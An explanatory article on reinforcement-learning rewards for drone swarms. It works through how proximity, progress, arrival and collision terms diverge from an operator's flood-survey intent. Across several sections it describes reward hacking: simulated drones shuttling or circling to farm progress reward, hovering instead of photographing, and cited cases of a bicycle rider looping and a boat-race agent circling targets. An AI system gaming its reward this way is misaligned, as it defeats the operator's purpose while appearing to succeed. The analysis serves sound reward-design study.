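# Proximity and collision rewards for drone swarms, and how they diverge from mission intent

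## How a drone swarm is trained by reward, and what its operator wants

A drone swarm is a group of uncrewed aircraft that coordinate their movements, so that one person can direct the whole group without piloting each machine. Engineers can write that coordination by hand, for instance as a planner that computes a path for every drone. They can also have software learn it through reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error in which the software receives a number after each action and adjusts its behaviour to increase the total. The reward function is the formula that produces these numbers. For swarms it commonly has two main parts, one that rises as a drone nears the place it should be and one that penalises collisions. An operator who sends a swarm over a flood wants pictures of the ground in time to act on them, but the swarm can score well on both parts without producing them.

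### From a reward to a policy

Batra, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Decentralized Control of Quadrotor Swarms with End-to-end Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained control policies for small quadrotors in simulation and then used them to fly real ones. Their setup has all the basic parts of training a swarm by reward.

At each time step, a simulated drone observes its position relative to a goal point, its velocity, its orientation and rate of rotation, and the relative positions and velocities of six neighbours. The policy, here a neural network, turns these observations into thrust for four motors. The simulator then moves the drone, computes the reward and starts the next step a hundredth of a second later. Each practice flight, or episode, lasts 16 seconds (1,600 steps) and takes place in a virtual room 10 m on a side.

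Training tries to maximise the return, which is the sum of the rewards over a flight with later rewards counted for less:

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \gamma^3 r_3 + \dots$$

Here $r_0$ is the reward at the present step and $\gamma$ is the discount factor, a number below 1. Batra and colleagues set it at 0.99. At a hundred steps per second, a reward one second away counts for $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%, of its full value, and a reward five seconds away counts for less than 1%. Training therefore mainly optimizes reward over roughly the next second or two, which is enough for dodging a neighbour in a small room.

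During training, the policy network outputs an average and a spread for each motor's thrust, and the drone draws its action at random from that range, so it responds slightly differently to similar situations. A second network, the value function, estimates the return to expect from each situation. The algorithm repeatedly adjusts the policy, making an action more likely if it led to a higher return than estimated and less likely if it led to a lower one. The algorithm in this case, Proximal Policy Optimization, also limits how much each update can change the policy. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Swarm Planetary Exploration* (Menor de Oñate and van Kampen, 2026) uses a version that gives no further credit once an action's probability has moved by 20%. After training, engineers can discard the value function and load only the policy onto the robots.

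Nothing in this loop refers to a mission, so designers can convey their aims to the policy only through the practice scenarios, the observation and the reward. The observation also limits what the reward can teach. When Batra and colleagues removed the information about neighbours and kept the reward, the drones still got close to their targets but could not avoid hitting each other. Similarly, a penalty for flying low over people cannot teach a drone to stay clear of them if its observation contains nothing about people.

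The drones in such a swarm usually all run copies of the same policy, each acting on its own observation. This makes training efficient, because experience from one drone improves them all. Menor de Oñate and van Kampen pool the experience of seven simulated robots in a single store. Batra and colleagues simulated 4,608 quadrotors at once, in groups of eight, and in under 19 hours gathered roughly 15 months of flight, divided among four policies trained in parallel. Sharing a policy also means that if the reward favours a bad habit, all eight drones in a group have it and tend to show it in the same circumstances.

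Batra and colleagues added motor lag and sensor noise to the simulation, with noise levels measured on real quadrotors, and a much smaller network then flew up to eight real drones without further training. These flights took place in an indoor laboratory, where an external motion-capture system supplied the drones' positions. In simulation, the larger network kept eight drones an average of 0.42 m from their targets, with 0.02 collisions per drone per minute. Those figures measure the same two things as the main parts of the reward. That is reasonable here because the mission was very nearly just to stay close to a target position and avoid collisions. Problems start when designers use the same reward for missions in which reaching a position is only a means to another goal.

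### What the operator wants

The US Army uses commander's intent to tell subordinates what to achieve when the detailed plan no longer fits. It is a short statement of an operation's purpose, key tasks and end state, meaning the conditions that should hold when the operation is over. Subordinates who lose contact with headquarters, or find the situation changed, can use it to work out new tasks for themselves.

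Lieutenant Colonel Matthew Corbett, writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, proposes giving drones a version of commander's intent. In his example, a reconnaissance drone that loses its radio link to jamming falls back on key tasks its operators loaded before launch. It visits the listed areas, looks for the listed objects and works out where they are. Then it flies back towards the place where it lost contact until it can transmit, because the unit can't use findings it hasn't received. Corbett concentrates on key tasks because they are discrete and translate most easily into machine inputs. That is a sensible engineering choice, but it leaves out the purpose, which is the part of intent that matters most when things go wrong. A list of tasks serves the purpose only while circumstances resemble those the planner had in mind, and a soldier relies on the purpose to judge when to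 abandon the list. Corbett writes that no single military drone yet combines the abilities his scheme needs.

A civilian search tasking serves a similar purpose in plainer language. The coordinator gives a drone team an area, a description of who or what is missing, a deadline for results and a list of hazards to avoid. A good tasking also gives the reason for the search, so a team that finds a blocked road on the way to its sector knows the road is worth reporting.

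Suppose a river has burst its banks, and an operator launches eight drones towards a flooded zone of 100 m radius whose centre is 2 km away. The operator wants images of the whole zone delivered within 15 minutes of launch, without low flight over people. In terms of commander's intent, the purpose is for boat crews to learn where people are stranded. The end state is that the coordinator has a complete set of images by minute 15, and the key tasks are to reach the zone, photograph it and send the pictures. The ban on low flight over people applies whatever happens to the rest of the plan.

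Eight drones have ample time to do the job. The outward flight takes 200 seconds at 10 m/s, which leaves 700 seconds. The zone covers about 31,400 square metres, or 3,900 for each drone. A drone that photographs a strip 20 m wide at 5 m/s covers 100 square metres per second, so it would finish its share in about 40 seconds, ignoring turns and overlaps. If four drones dropped out, the other four would still finish with many minutes to spare. A lack of time or aircraft is therefore unlikely to be the reason if the swarm fails.

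The operator's success also has a natural mission measure, a number that directly records the outcome the operator wants. Here it is the share of those 31,400 square metres for which the coordinator has usable images at minute 15. A separate count of low passes over people covers the limit, and a reward based on proximity and collisions includes neither number.

### Why designers do not simply reward the mission

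The obvious remedy is to make the mission measure the reward. Two things stand in the way, and both are serious.

The first is that success is rare at the start of training. An untrained policy produces nearly random thrust, so the drone struggles to stay in the air, let alone cross 2 km of country and photograph a flood. If the only reward comes at minute 15, nearly every early flight scores zero, and the algorithm has no way to tell which actions to reinforce.

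The policy would learn little even from a lucky success, because discounting shrinks the final reward to almost nothing at the moment of launch. A fifteen-minute flight at a hundred steps per second has 90,000 steps, and a discount factor of 0.99 per step multiplies the reward by about 10^-393 over that span. Engineers can leave stabilisation to an ordinary autopilot and have the learned policy choose a direction once a second, which cuts the flight to 900 decisions. If they also raise the discount factor to 0.999, the final reward keeps about 41% of its value at launch. But each early decision shares the credit with hundreds of later ones, so it takes a great many flights to tell which of them mattered.

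Menor de Oñate and van Kampen, at Delft University of Technology, trained simulated robots that earn a point for each target they find and lose a fraction of a point for each collision. They deliberately left out any reward for being near a target. They say such a reward can speed up learning, but it also builds in the designer's idea of how to search and so makes it harder to discover a better one. The robots learned to explore and cooperate, and some of the policies also worked in environments they had not met in training. The evidence is limited in places because the simulated world was two-dimensional and the computing budget allowed only one training run per setting.

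The setup also made rewards easy to find. The map was 100 units on a side and held 140 targets, and the robots started near its centre, so even aimless wandering would lead them to some. Photographing a flood could also be rewarded one patch of ground at a time, but the drones in the flood example must fly 1.9 km before they reach the first patch. Over that distance a reward for finds gives no guidance, while collisions are possible from the first second. Menor de Oñate and van Kampen encountered a mild form of this problem when their robots learned to stay still unless the collision penalty was kept small relative to the value of a target.

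The second obstacle is computation. To score the flood mission at every step, a simulator would have to model what each camera sees, whether the radio link carries the images and where people are standing. Someone would also have to decide when a picture is good enough to show a person on a roof. Calculating the distance to the zone takes only two positions, which the simulator already has. The difference matters when training uses as many samples as it did for Batra and colleagues, about 61,000 a second.

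So designers use a proxy reward, one that is easy to compute and usually rises with mission success. For example, they might reward drones for getting closer to the flood, since no drone can photograph a zone it never reaches. Designers also speed up learning by rewarding intermediate behaviour that looks helpful, a practice called reward shaping. Batra and colleagues included small penalties for spinning, tilting and heavy thrust, mainly so that the drones would first learn to fly level. Without such help the swarm might learn nothing, but with it, training maximises something other than what the operator asked for. When a policy gains reward in a way that defeats the reward's purpose, researchers call it reward hacking.

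### What is known about the swarms now flying

The swarm that Batra and colleagues flew in 2021 is a documented case of training by reward. The Delft work of 2026 took place entirely in simulation. Official accounts of the outdoor trials of 2025 and 2026 give the number of drones and the operator's role, but seldom explain how the software came to choose the drones' movements.

In the 2025 British trial described in ASDNews' *Successful Trial Paves the Way for Improved Reconnaissance on Army Operations* (2025), one operator controlled three uncrewed air and land vehicles, and swarms were still the next stage. By September 2026, the Army had completed eight weeks of experiments with a swarm of eight aircraft, according to Dstl, the defence ministry's science laboratory. BlueBear, a Saab company, and a consortium led by Applied Intuition supplied competing systems. Dstl does not disclose how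 either team made its control software. When Janes, the defence publisher, looked into the consortium's contract, its interviewee declined to give further details, citing ministry restrictions.

Dstl says more about machine learning for cameras. The UK government's *developing drone technology for future warfare* presents a computer-vision system called ANVIL as a building block for swarming. But learning to recognise objects in a picture does not teach software where to fly, and reports of "AI-enabled" swarms are often unclear about which of these skills the software has learned.

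In June 2026, British, American and Australian soldiers tested drone swarms on Salisbury Plain. According to the Romanian news agency Mediafax, up to six drones at a time scanned designated zones while software coordinated them and sent images to the user. Apart from its purpose, the trial was close to the flood example. The Australian Department of Defence's *AUKUS partners test drone swarm tactics* (2026) describes the soldiers programming the swarms. This suggests that people set the tasks, but a single verb in a news item is not enough evidence to establish how the drones worked out their paths.

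The main American effort is Swarm Forge, a Pentagon programme that tests swarms from many firms in rounds called Crucibles. The second round ran in Florida in late June 2026. Jamison (2026), in *DOW CDAO Selects 25 Companies for Crucible 2 Swarm Forge Initiative*, lists the firms and notes that human oversight stays in place, but does not describe training methods. One participant, Auterion, has shown a system in which a person sets the goals. According to InternetUA's *Bloomberg* (2026), a Ukrainian retelling of a Bloomberg article, the operator marked a separate point for each of five drones on a camera image of an old tank, and each drone flew to its point. The retelling does not describe how Auterion developed the flight software.

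The same article describes a failure in the June round. Some drones proposed civilian pickup trucks outside the designated area of operations as targets, and human commanders rejected the proposals. A defence official suspected that the recognition software had fallen back on earlier training with white pickups in a desert. If so, the fault was in recognition, and the episode is not evidence about flight rewards. It does show that the software did not apply a limit that the commanders took for granted.

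The public evidence doesn't show whether any of these field swarms was trained by reward. That matters less than one might expect for the match between score and mission, because a planner also has a score, usually called a cost function, and picks the path that makes it smallest. Batra and colleagues compared their learned policy with a planner of this kind. Each drone computes a safe region, which is the set of points closer to it than to any neighbour, minus a margin, and then steers to the point in that region nearest its target.

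The planner requires drones to stay in the safe region, whereas a reward function can trade a crash for a shorter distance to the target. This rule made the planned drones cautious, and they moved to their targets at about 1 m/s, compared with up to 4 m/s for the learned policy. But within the safe region, the planner still minimises distance to the target, the same quantity used in the learned policy's reward. If all eight drones are given the centre of the flooded zone as their target, the planner will pack them around that point as tightly as the margins allow and hold them there, leaving most of the zone unphotographed.

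## Rewarding drones for getting close to the target zone

A designer who wants drones to reach a target zone can penalize them at every step for their distance from it, reward them for each metre they get closer, reward them for time spent inside it, or give a single bonus for arriving. Training on these rewards can produce very different flights, even though they all seem to encourage the same behaviour. Their names in the literature do little to distinguish them, because drone papers use "progress" both for being near a goal and for getting nearer to it.

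The differences are easy to calculate for the flood mission, which has a 2 km flight at 10 m/s, a zone of 100 m radius and a limit of 900 seconds. The calculations assume one decision per second, a weight of 1 on every term and, for now, no discounting.

### Paying for position

The simplest proximity term charges for distance at every step:

$$r_t = -\lambda d_t$$

Here $d_t$ is the drone's distance from its goal and $\lambda$ is a positive weight. *QuadSwarm* (Huang, Batra et al., 2023), a simulator for training several drones at once, provides a position reward of this kind, a constant times the distance to the goal. *E2E-Fly* (Sun, Li et al., 2026) includes the same formula in a manual of rewards for common quadrotor tasks.

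The best policy under this reward is to fly straight to the goal point and hover there. That is enough for station-keeping, but a survey requires the drone to move around. The reward gives no points for pictures, and the average point in a disc is two-thirds of the radius from its centre, or 67 m in the flooded zone. A drone that spends 40 seconds photographing the zone therefore scores about 2,700 points less than one that hovers over the centre.

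Straight-line distance is also a poor guide when a drone can't fly straight to the target zone. A drone that has flown up against a ridge may have to back away to get round it, and it receives a larger penalty at every step of the detour. *Keeping Your Distance*, a paper on rewards of this type, warns that simple distance shaping often fails because learning gets stuck in local optima, where no small change improves the drone's behaviour.

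Hong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *CMRL*, trained a drone to reach goals among obstacles with a variant that imposes a per-step penalty of 0.01 times the logarithm of the horizontal distance. Halving the distance reduces the penalty by about 0.007 per step, whether the drone goes from 2 km to 1 km or from 20 m to 10 m, so each metre has a larger effect as the drone gets closer. There is no bonus for arrival, but arriving ends the episode and stops the penalties, which creates an incentive to arrive quickly.

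This works only because the reward at each step is negative. Suppose a designer adds 2,000 to it, so that the drone earns $2{,}000 - d_t$ per step, and the episode ends when the drone reaches the edge of the zone. Near positions still score better than far ones. But a drone that reaches the zone after 190 seconds collects about 180,000 points, while one that stops a metre short and hovers for the remaining 710 seconds collects about 1.5 million. Under the original reward, hovering there would have reduced its total by about 72,000. Knox's lecture slides, *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, give the general rule that adding a constant to the reward leaves the best policies unchanged if all possible flights from a given state last equally long. Tasks that end on success or failure do not meet that condition.

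A payment for each step inside the zone is positive by design:

$$r_t = \begin{cases} c & \text{if } d_t \le R \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

With $c = 1$ and $R = 100$ m, a drone that enters after 190 seconds and stays earns 710. It earns the same wherever it flies inside the zone, so the reward no longer favours the centre. It also earns the same whether it surveys or idles, and small penalties on thrust and tilt, like those of Batra and colleagues, could then make idling score higher. If the simulator ends the episode once the drone has all its pictures, it earns only about 40 by finishing promptly, compared with 710 if it leaves a last patch unphotographed.

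A reward term unrelated to distance can create the same incentive. In *Zero-Shot Scalable Resilience in UAV Swarms*, Lin, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained simulated swarms to reconnect after heavy losses had split their radio network. Successful reconnection is rare early in training, so they also reward drones for moving as an expert method would. This reward is $-\log(1 - D)$, where $D$ is a second neural network's estimate of the probability that the move came from the expert. The reward is positive for every possible $D$, and is 0.69 per step at $D = 0.5$. Taken alone, it would therefore reward a swarm for staying disconnected as long as possible.

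Lin and colleagues subtract a small amount from the reward at every step to discourage loitering, and their success bonus shrinks with time. A swarm that runs out of time loses reward for each fragment still separate. They also scale the bonus to the time the expert needed, because a mild split takes tens of steps to repair and a severe one takes several hundred, so a fixed step penalty would bias learning towards the short cases. This balance of rewards and penalties seems to have worked in simulation, where the trained swarms reconnected 24.1% faster on average than swarms using the best competing method.

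### Paying for progress

The other common approach pays for the change in distance since the last step:

$$r_t = \lambda (d_{t-1} - d_t)$$

According to Sun and colleagues, reward functions for drone racing typically give this term a high weight, alongside a large crash penalty and a bonus for success. The term suits racing well because the mission is to get to the next gate quickly.

The formula adds points when the drone approaches the target and subtracts them when it retreats. A designer might remove the subtraction to avoid penalising detours. The drone could then gain 10 points by flying 10 m towards the flood, fly 10 m back without losing any, and repeat. In 900 seconds at 10 m/s, it would fly 9,000 m, half of it inward, and score 4,500 points without getting closer than 1,990 m to the centre. A drone that flies the 2 km to the centre and works there would score 2,000.

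A drone can exploit this reward more by flying to the centre and shuttling there for the remaining 700 seconds than by shuttling at the launch site. On any route, its inward metres minus its outward metres equal its net progress towards the centre, which is at most 2,000. Their sum is at most 9,000, so the inward metres cannot exceed $(9{,}000 + 2{,}000)/2 = 5{,}500$. Shuttling at the centre reaches that maximum, and an observer who checked only whether the drones had arrived would not detect it.

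Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) met this problem in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, when they trained software to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. They rewarded riding towards the goal without penalising riding away from it, and the software learned to ride in circles. The circles had a radius of 20 to 50 m, according to their description as quoted in Klassen (2016), *Policy invariance under reward transformations*.

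A bicycle cannot reverse on the spot, so it circles instead of shuttling. If the goal lies outside the circle, each lap brings the rider closer by one diameter and then takes it the same distance away. The rider earns reward only for the approach, which amounts to one metre for every $\pi$ metres ridden. A fixed-wing drone cannot reverse on the spot either. If it circled near its launch point for 15 minutes, it would earn $9{,}000/\pi$, or about 2,865, which is still more than the 2,000 for going to the flood.

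Knox gives a simple example of the error. If software moving across a grid receives a reward of 1 for every step towards a goal and 0 for any other step, its task is to maximise the number of steps towards the goal, and the reward gives it no incentive to finish. With a reward of −1 per step until it reaches the goal, its task is to arrive in the fewest steps, as the designer intended.

Sun and colleagues print the progress term as $\lambda \lVert d_{t-1} - d_t \rVert$. Distances are single numbers, so the bars take the absolute value, and a drone gets the same reward for moving 10 m away from the target as for moving 10 m closer. This is probably a mistake in the formula, since their text describes a reward for reducing distance. But a programmer who copied it literally would give a drone a reward of 9,000 for flying directly away from the flood for 15 minutes.

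Charging for retreat at the same rate removes the profit from shuttling, because all the intermediate distances cancel:

$$(d_0 - d_1) + (d_1 - d_2) + \dots + (d_{T-1} - d_T) = d_0 - d_T$$

A drone's total reward for a flight is its starting distance from the centre minus its final distance. The drone that shuttles back and forth and ends where it began earns 0, and the one that ends over the centre earns 2,000. Of the four possible flights scored below, the two that take pictures start and finish their survey at the centre, and the one that flies home waits there until time runs out.

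| Flight | Pictures delivered | Charge for distance | Progress, retreat free | Progress, retreat charged | Seconds in zone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flies to the centre and hovers | No | −200,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 710 |
| Photographs its share, transmits from the zone and hovers at the centre | Yes | −203,000 | 2,000 to 2,100 | 2,000 | 710 |
| Photographs its share and carries the pictures home | Yes | −1,323,000 | 2,000 to 2,100 | 0 | 60 |
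| Shuttles near the launch point | No | −1,796,000 | 4,500 | 0 | 0 |

Penalizing retreat stops the shuttling, but a drone that carries its pictures home now scores the same as one that never went. Corbett's reconnaissance drone should bring its findings back when jamming cuts its radio link. None of these rewards gives a drone that photographs the zone and transmits the pictures more than a trivial advantage over one that only hovers.

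### Paying once, on arrival

An arrival bonus pays a fixed amount when the drone reaches the goal and nothing before. Li, Fang and colleagues (2023) set theirs at 8 in *UAV Obstacle Avoidance by Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement in Arbitrary 3D Environment*. If the drone can collect the bonus only once, it cannot gain by shuttling or loitering, and with discounting, an earlier arrival is worth more.

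Like any rare reward, the bonus gives an untrained drone almost nothing to learn from. Li and colleagues use a discount factor of 0.98 per step, so their bonus of 8 is worth only 0.14 to a drone 200 steps from earning it.

If the drone can collect the bonus repeatedly, the shuttling problem returns, because it can cross the boundary, leave and cross again. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) cites a well-known case from a boat-racing game, in which software received rewards for hitting targets along the course. It learned to drive in circles and hit the same targets repeatedly without completing the lap. Ending the episode on arrival prevents this, but a policy trained that way would reach the flood without having practised any of the work there.

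### Guidance that does not change the goal

An arrival bonus, or better still a reward for delivered pictures, needs some guidance to go with it. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out what guidance a designer can add without changing which policy is best. The designer first chooses a potential, $\Phi(s)$, which assigns a number to every state $s$. For a drone, the obvious choice is minus the distance to the goal. Each move from a state $s$ to a state $s'$ then earns an extra reward of

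$$F(s, s') = \gamma \Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

This is the two-way progress reward with the discount factor $\gamma$ added. Without $\gamma$ in the reward, discounting prevents gains and losses from cancelling exactly. At $\gamma = 0.999$, a drone that flies 10 m toward the zone and then 10 m back would gain 10 and lose only 9.99, so flying back and forth would earn a small net reward.

The proof adds up the extra rewards over a flight of $T$ steps, discounting each in the usual way:

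$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t \left[ \gamma \Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t) \right] = \gamma^T \Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

Every potential between the first and the last is added once and subtracted once, so only the first and last remain. If the designer sets the potential to zero whenever the flight ends, the extra rewards total $-\Phi(s_0)$, which depends only on where the drone started. All policies gain the same amount, so whichever was best under the original reward is still best.

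For the flood, the shaping adds 2,000 to the return of every flight, including one that never leaves the launch point. Only the timing differs between flights. At $\gamma = 0.999$, the shaping reward for the first step is about 12 if the drone approaches at full speed, 2 if it stays put and −8 if it retreats, so the learning algorithm gets useful feedback from the first second. A drone that stays at the launch point receives 2 per second and then, when time runs out and the potential drops to zero, a final reward equal to its remaining distance. Leaving out that final reward would break the guarantee. At minute 15, the last term in the sum would still be about 810 higher for a drone over the centre than for one 2 km away, so the shaping would reward drones for being near the centre.

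Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that any extra reward on moves between states changes the best policy in some task if it lacks this form. They traced several well-known failures of shaping to such rewards. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) extends the result to the full set of reward changes that leave a given task's best policies intact.

The guarantee concerns the best possible policy, and a neural network trained for a finite time may learn a different one. Knox says users often overlook the guarantee's assumptions, which include a task that is sure to end and a method that stores a separate estimate for every state. Drone networks do not store estimates this way. In a swarm, where each drone's best action also depends on the others, the shaping preserves the set of equilibria, which are combinations of policies from which no drone gains by deviating alone. It may still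 change which equilibrium the training reaches.

Knox's review of reward functions for self-driving cars suggests that designers seldom use the safe form of shaping. Of the 19 papers, 13 used shaping. None of the eight shaped rewards that he and his colleagues could analyse in full used a recognised safe method, and only two of the papers acknowledged the shaping. He recommends writing the true reward first and keeping any shaping as a separate function.

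The true reward should match the mission before shaping is added, because potential-based shaping preserves the optimal policies of whatever reward it is added to. If the true reward is the share of the zone covered by delivered photographs, adding a distance potential helps the drones find the zone without changing which behavior is optimal. But if the true reward penalizes distance or rewards time in the zone, hovering already scores at least as well as surveying, and shaping doesn't change that.

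### Confusing value with reward

A distance penalty and a distance potential both assume, correctly, that a drone near the flood is better placed than one far away. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* explains that direct shaping, such as the distance penalty, adds the potential itself to the reward at every step, whereas potential-based shaping rewards only improvement.

Marklund and colleagues explain why directly rewarding a step towards a goal can go so badly wrong. A state's reward is what the software receives for being in that state, and its value is the future reward the software can expect from there. When a drone has just reached the flood, it has delivered no pictures, so the true reward for that state is zero, but the value is high because the drone can now take them. A designer who rewards the drone for being there has mistaken value for reward and so treated a means as an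 end.

They define the confusion exactly. A proxy reward $\hat r$ conflates the true reward $r$ with the value $V_*$ if, after rescaling and adding a constant, it equals

$$(1 - \beta)\, r + \beta V_*$$

for some $\beta$ above 0 and up to 1. The number $\beta$ measures the degree of conflation.

Their example has three states. In the common state the reward is 0, and each attempt to leave succeeds only with a small probability $\epsilon$. Success leads to the instrumental state, where the reward is −1. From there the software can stay or move on to the terminal state, which gives a large reward $M$ and leads back to the common state. Suppose that $M$ is 100 and $\epsilon$ is 1 in 100. Software that always moves on takes about 102 steps per round and earns 99, an average of 0.97 per step. Now suppose the designer gets one number wrong and gives the instrumental state a reward of 5, one-twentieth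 of $M$. Under the mistaken reward, moving on earns an average of 1.03 per step, while staying in the instrumental state earns 5. The software therefore stays there permanently, and its true reward is −1 at every step, the worst possible result.

Marklund and colleagues prove that this can happen with any fixed degree of conflation, however small, if $M$ is large enough and $\epsilon$ small enough. They identify two conditions behind it. High-reward states must be hard to revisit, and the software must be able to occupy some high-value, low-reward states any number of times.

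The flood mission roughly fits both. A drone can deliver a complete set of pictures only once per flight, but it can hover over the zone every second. The fit is loose because the theorem covers only the three-state example and an endless process, while the flight stops at minute 15. Marklund and colleagues say their definition is probably too strict for real settings, though they expect the same problem to appear there. I think the argument is most useful for explaining why a distance measure that is safe as a potential becomes risky when used directly as a reward.

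Asking people to judge flights may not avoid the confusion. An operator who compares two short clips will probably prefer the one in which the drone gets closer to the flood, even if neither drone takes a picture. Software that fits a reward to such choices may then reward closeness as if it were the operator's goal. Van Roy (2025), in *Reward Learning*, gives an example from the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the player must climb a ladder on the way to a key. Software trained on a reward learned from human choices stalled at the top of the ladder. He describes a remedy that learns reward and value as two separate functions and assumes that people judge a clip partly by what they expect to happen next.

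### Patching the route with more terms

Designers often respond to an unwanted route by adding a penalty for it. A well-documented example is the reward Li and colleagues wrote for flights through simulated cities, villages and forests. It has a bonus of 8 for arrival, a penalty of 12 for a collision or for leaving the area, and three other terms that shape the route.

The wander penalty subtracts from the drone's reward at every step until it arrives. The penalty is 0.02 per step for targets within 100 m of the start and proportionally smaller for longer trips, so that a drone is not penalized more just because its target is farther away. On a short trip, a drone that wanders for all 600 steps of an episode loses 12 points, the same as for a collision.

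Without the height penalty, a drone may learn to fly over every obstacle instead of around it. The penalty is zero within 10 m of the target's height, 0.1 per step between 10 and 20 m, and 0.2 per step beyond that. Forty steps at the highest penalty cancel the arrival bonus. Li and colleagues send a command at least every half second, so forty steps take at most 20 seconds.

The yaw penalty applies when the drone's heading is 15 degrees or more away from the target, and is 0.2 per step at a right angle. It is meant to keep the drone on course, but a drone has to turn away from its target to get round a building, and the larger the building, the larger the total penalty. Li and colleagues therefore switch the penalty off while the drone is avoiding an obstacle, and instead reward it for heading towards a secondary target in open space.

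The drone must then detect when it is avoiding something, which is hard while it is still learning to navigate. So human experts labelled 2,000 short flight sequences, and Li and colleagues trained another network on the labels to recognise avoidance. They report that the resulting system trains faster and navigates more accurately than the version without human help. But repairing one penalty took an exception, a second target, a new reward and a second network, even though the mission was only to reach a point.

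On a survey, these penalties would also penalise useful behaviour. The wander penalty continues until arrival, so a drone loses reward for any time it spends looking at a blocked road on the way. The height penalty depends on where the designer puts the target point. If that point is low over the water, a drone that climbs to keep clear of people on the rooftops loses reward at every step, and the route with the smallest penalty is the low pass that the operator has forbidden.

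## Penalising collisions, and what a collision is worth in metres

Drones that all fly towards one flooded zone will meet on the way, and a reward for closeness to the zone does nothing to keep them apart. Designers therefore subtract points when drones collide, and usually also when they come close without touching. Adding these penalties to the proximity term sets an exchange rate between collisions and distance, even if the designer never thinks about it. The rate is the number of extra metres from the goal that lowers the reward as much as one collision.

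### The two penalties

The collision penalty is a fixed amount for each collision. The separation penalty is graded, and grows as two drones approach each other. Batra and colleagues, who call it a smooth proximity penalty, combine the two as

$$r^{\text{col}}_t = -\alpha_{\text{col}}\, c_t - \alpha_{\text{sep}} \sum_{j} \max\left(1 - \frac{\ell_j}{\ell_0},\, 0\right)$$

Here $c_t$ is 1 when the drone enters a new collision and 0 at every other step, so two drones that stay tangled receive the collision penalty only once. $\ell_j$ is the distance to neighbour $j$, measured between centres. The separation penalty starts when $\ell_j$ falls below $\ell_0$, which Batra and colleagues set at twice the size of the drone's frame, and increases linearly as $\ell_j$ shrinks.

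The collision penalty alone is a poor training signal because it is the same for two drones a centimetre apart as for two on opposite sides of the room. With the separation penalty, the reward starts to fall before contact, so the learning algorithm can discourage a bad course even if no crash has occurred.

Distance is only a rough guide to danger. A drone drifting past a wall is safer than one flying straight at it from the same distance, and Sun and colleagues include an avoidance term that accounts for the speed of approach. Their simpler version is a positive constant divided by the distance to the nearest obstacle. It is printed without a minus sign, so it would reward a drone for flying close to obstacles, although their text clearly intends a penalty.

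*Learning Speed Adaptation for Flight in Clutter* (2024) uses a reward that favours caution wherever a hand-written rule classes the surroundings as dangerous, which stops the policy from accelerating for immediate reward. Obstacle distance would be the wrong measure in this system because a separate planner largely determines where the drone flies, so a path close to an obstacle need not be risky.

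### Converting a collision into metres

Batra and colleagues deduct 5.0 points per collision, 1.0 point per second for each metre from the target, and up to 10 points per second for each neighbour that is too close. Simple arithmetic on these coefficients converts collisions into metres, although the paper does not include this conversion.

A drone hovering 1 m from its target loses 0.01 points per step, or 1 point per second at 100 steps per second. Without discounting, the 5-point collision penalty is therefore equivalent to 5 metre-seconds, such as 5 seconds spent 1 m away or 1 second spent 5 m away. One collision lowers the score as much as hovering 31 cm further from the target for a full 16-second flight.

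Training discounts later rewards, which changes the comparison. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, hovering at a distance of $d$ metres for ever costs

$$0.01\,d\,(1 + 0.99 + 0.99^2 + \dots) = \frac{0.01\,d}{1 - 0.99} = d$$

So a drone loses 1 point for hovering 1 m from its target for ever and 5 points for colliding immediately. It scores better by hovering anywhere within 5 m of the target for ever than by colliding now and then sitting exactly on the target. The practice room is 10 m on a side, so if the target is at the centre, a circle with a 5 m radius covers more than three-quarters of the floor.

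The penalty shrinks with the time until the collision, from 1.8 points at one second to 0.7 points at two seconds. A drone would therefore score higher by immediately moving 1 m closer to its target, even if that made a collision certain two seconds later.

When the collision risk is steady, discounting doesn't affect the trade-off between distance and collisions, because it shrinks both penalties equally. The penalty for being 1 m from the target is 60 points a minute, the same as for 12 collisions. Under these coefficients, moving 1 m closer therefore increases the reward as long as it adds fewer than 12 collisions a minute.

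The trained swarm of eight did far better than that. Each drone lost about 25 points a minute for the swarm's average distance of 0.42 m, and 0.1 for its 0.02 collisions a minute. Doubling the collisions would have reduced the reward by as much as moving every drone 1.7 mm further from its target. At this level of skill, the sum of the two terms almost entirely reflects distance, and an engineer who compared two policies by that sum could easily miss a large difference in their collision rates.

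The separation penalty is probably a large part of why the collision rate is low. If the frame is 10 cm across, the penalty begins at 20 cm. Inside that range, moving 1 cm closer to a neighbour lowers the reward by 0.5 points per second, while moving 1 cm closer to the target adds 0.01.

These figures follow the published formula, which discounts once per control step. If the training code held each action for two steps and discounted once per action, the total penalty for hovering would double, and an immediate collision would be penalised as much as hovering 2.5 m away forever. Control frequency matters for the same reason. Batra and colleagues multiply every coefficient except the collision penalty by the step length to make the reward independent of control frequency. This works for an undiscounted sum, but at 50 steps per second with the same discount factor, the 5 m would again become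 2.5 m, unless the designer also lowered the discount factor to about 0.98.

The exchange rate also depends on what a collision does in the simulator. In this one, colliding drones receive a brief random push and twist and then fly on. A real collision may destroy both drones and drop them on someone, so the 5-point penalty has to stand for everything the simulator leaves out.

Coefficients that suit a small room can be absurd outdoors. Suppose one of the flood drones, 2 km from the centre of the zone, could avoid a collision by waiting one second at the launch point. At 1 point per metre per second, waiting loses it 2,000 points before discounting. It would score higher by accepting 399 collisions than by waiting, if each collision were harmless.

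*Reinforcement Learning-Based Pathfinding for Multiple UAVs Facing Abrupt Hazardous Areas* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) avoids some of this by dividing each drone's distance by its starting distance. Every drone then loses 1 point per step at the start, however long its trip. The collision penalty is constant, so a collision is worth ten times as many metres on a 2 km trip as on a 200 m trip. The separation penalty has its own adjustable weight, which the paper describes as a setting for risk aversion.

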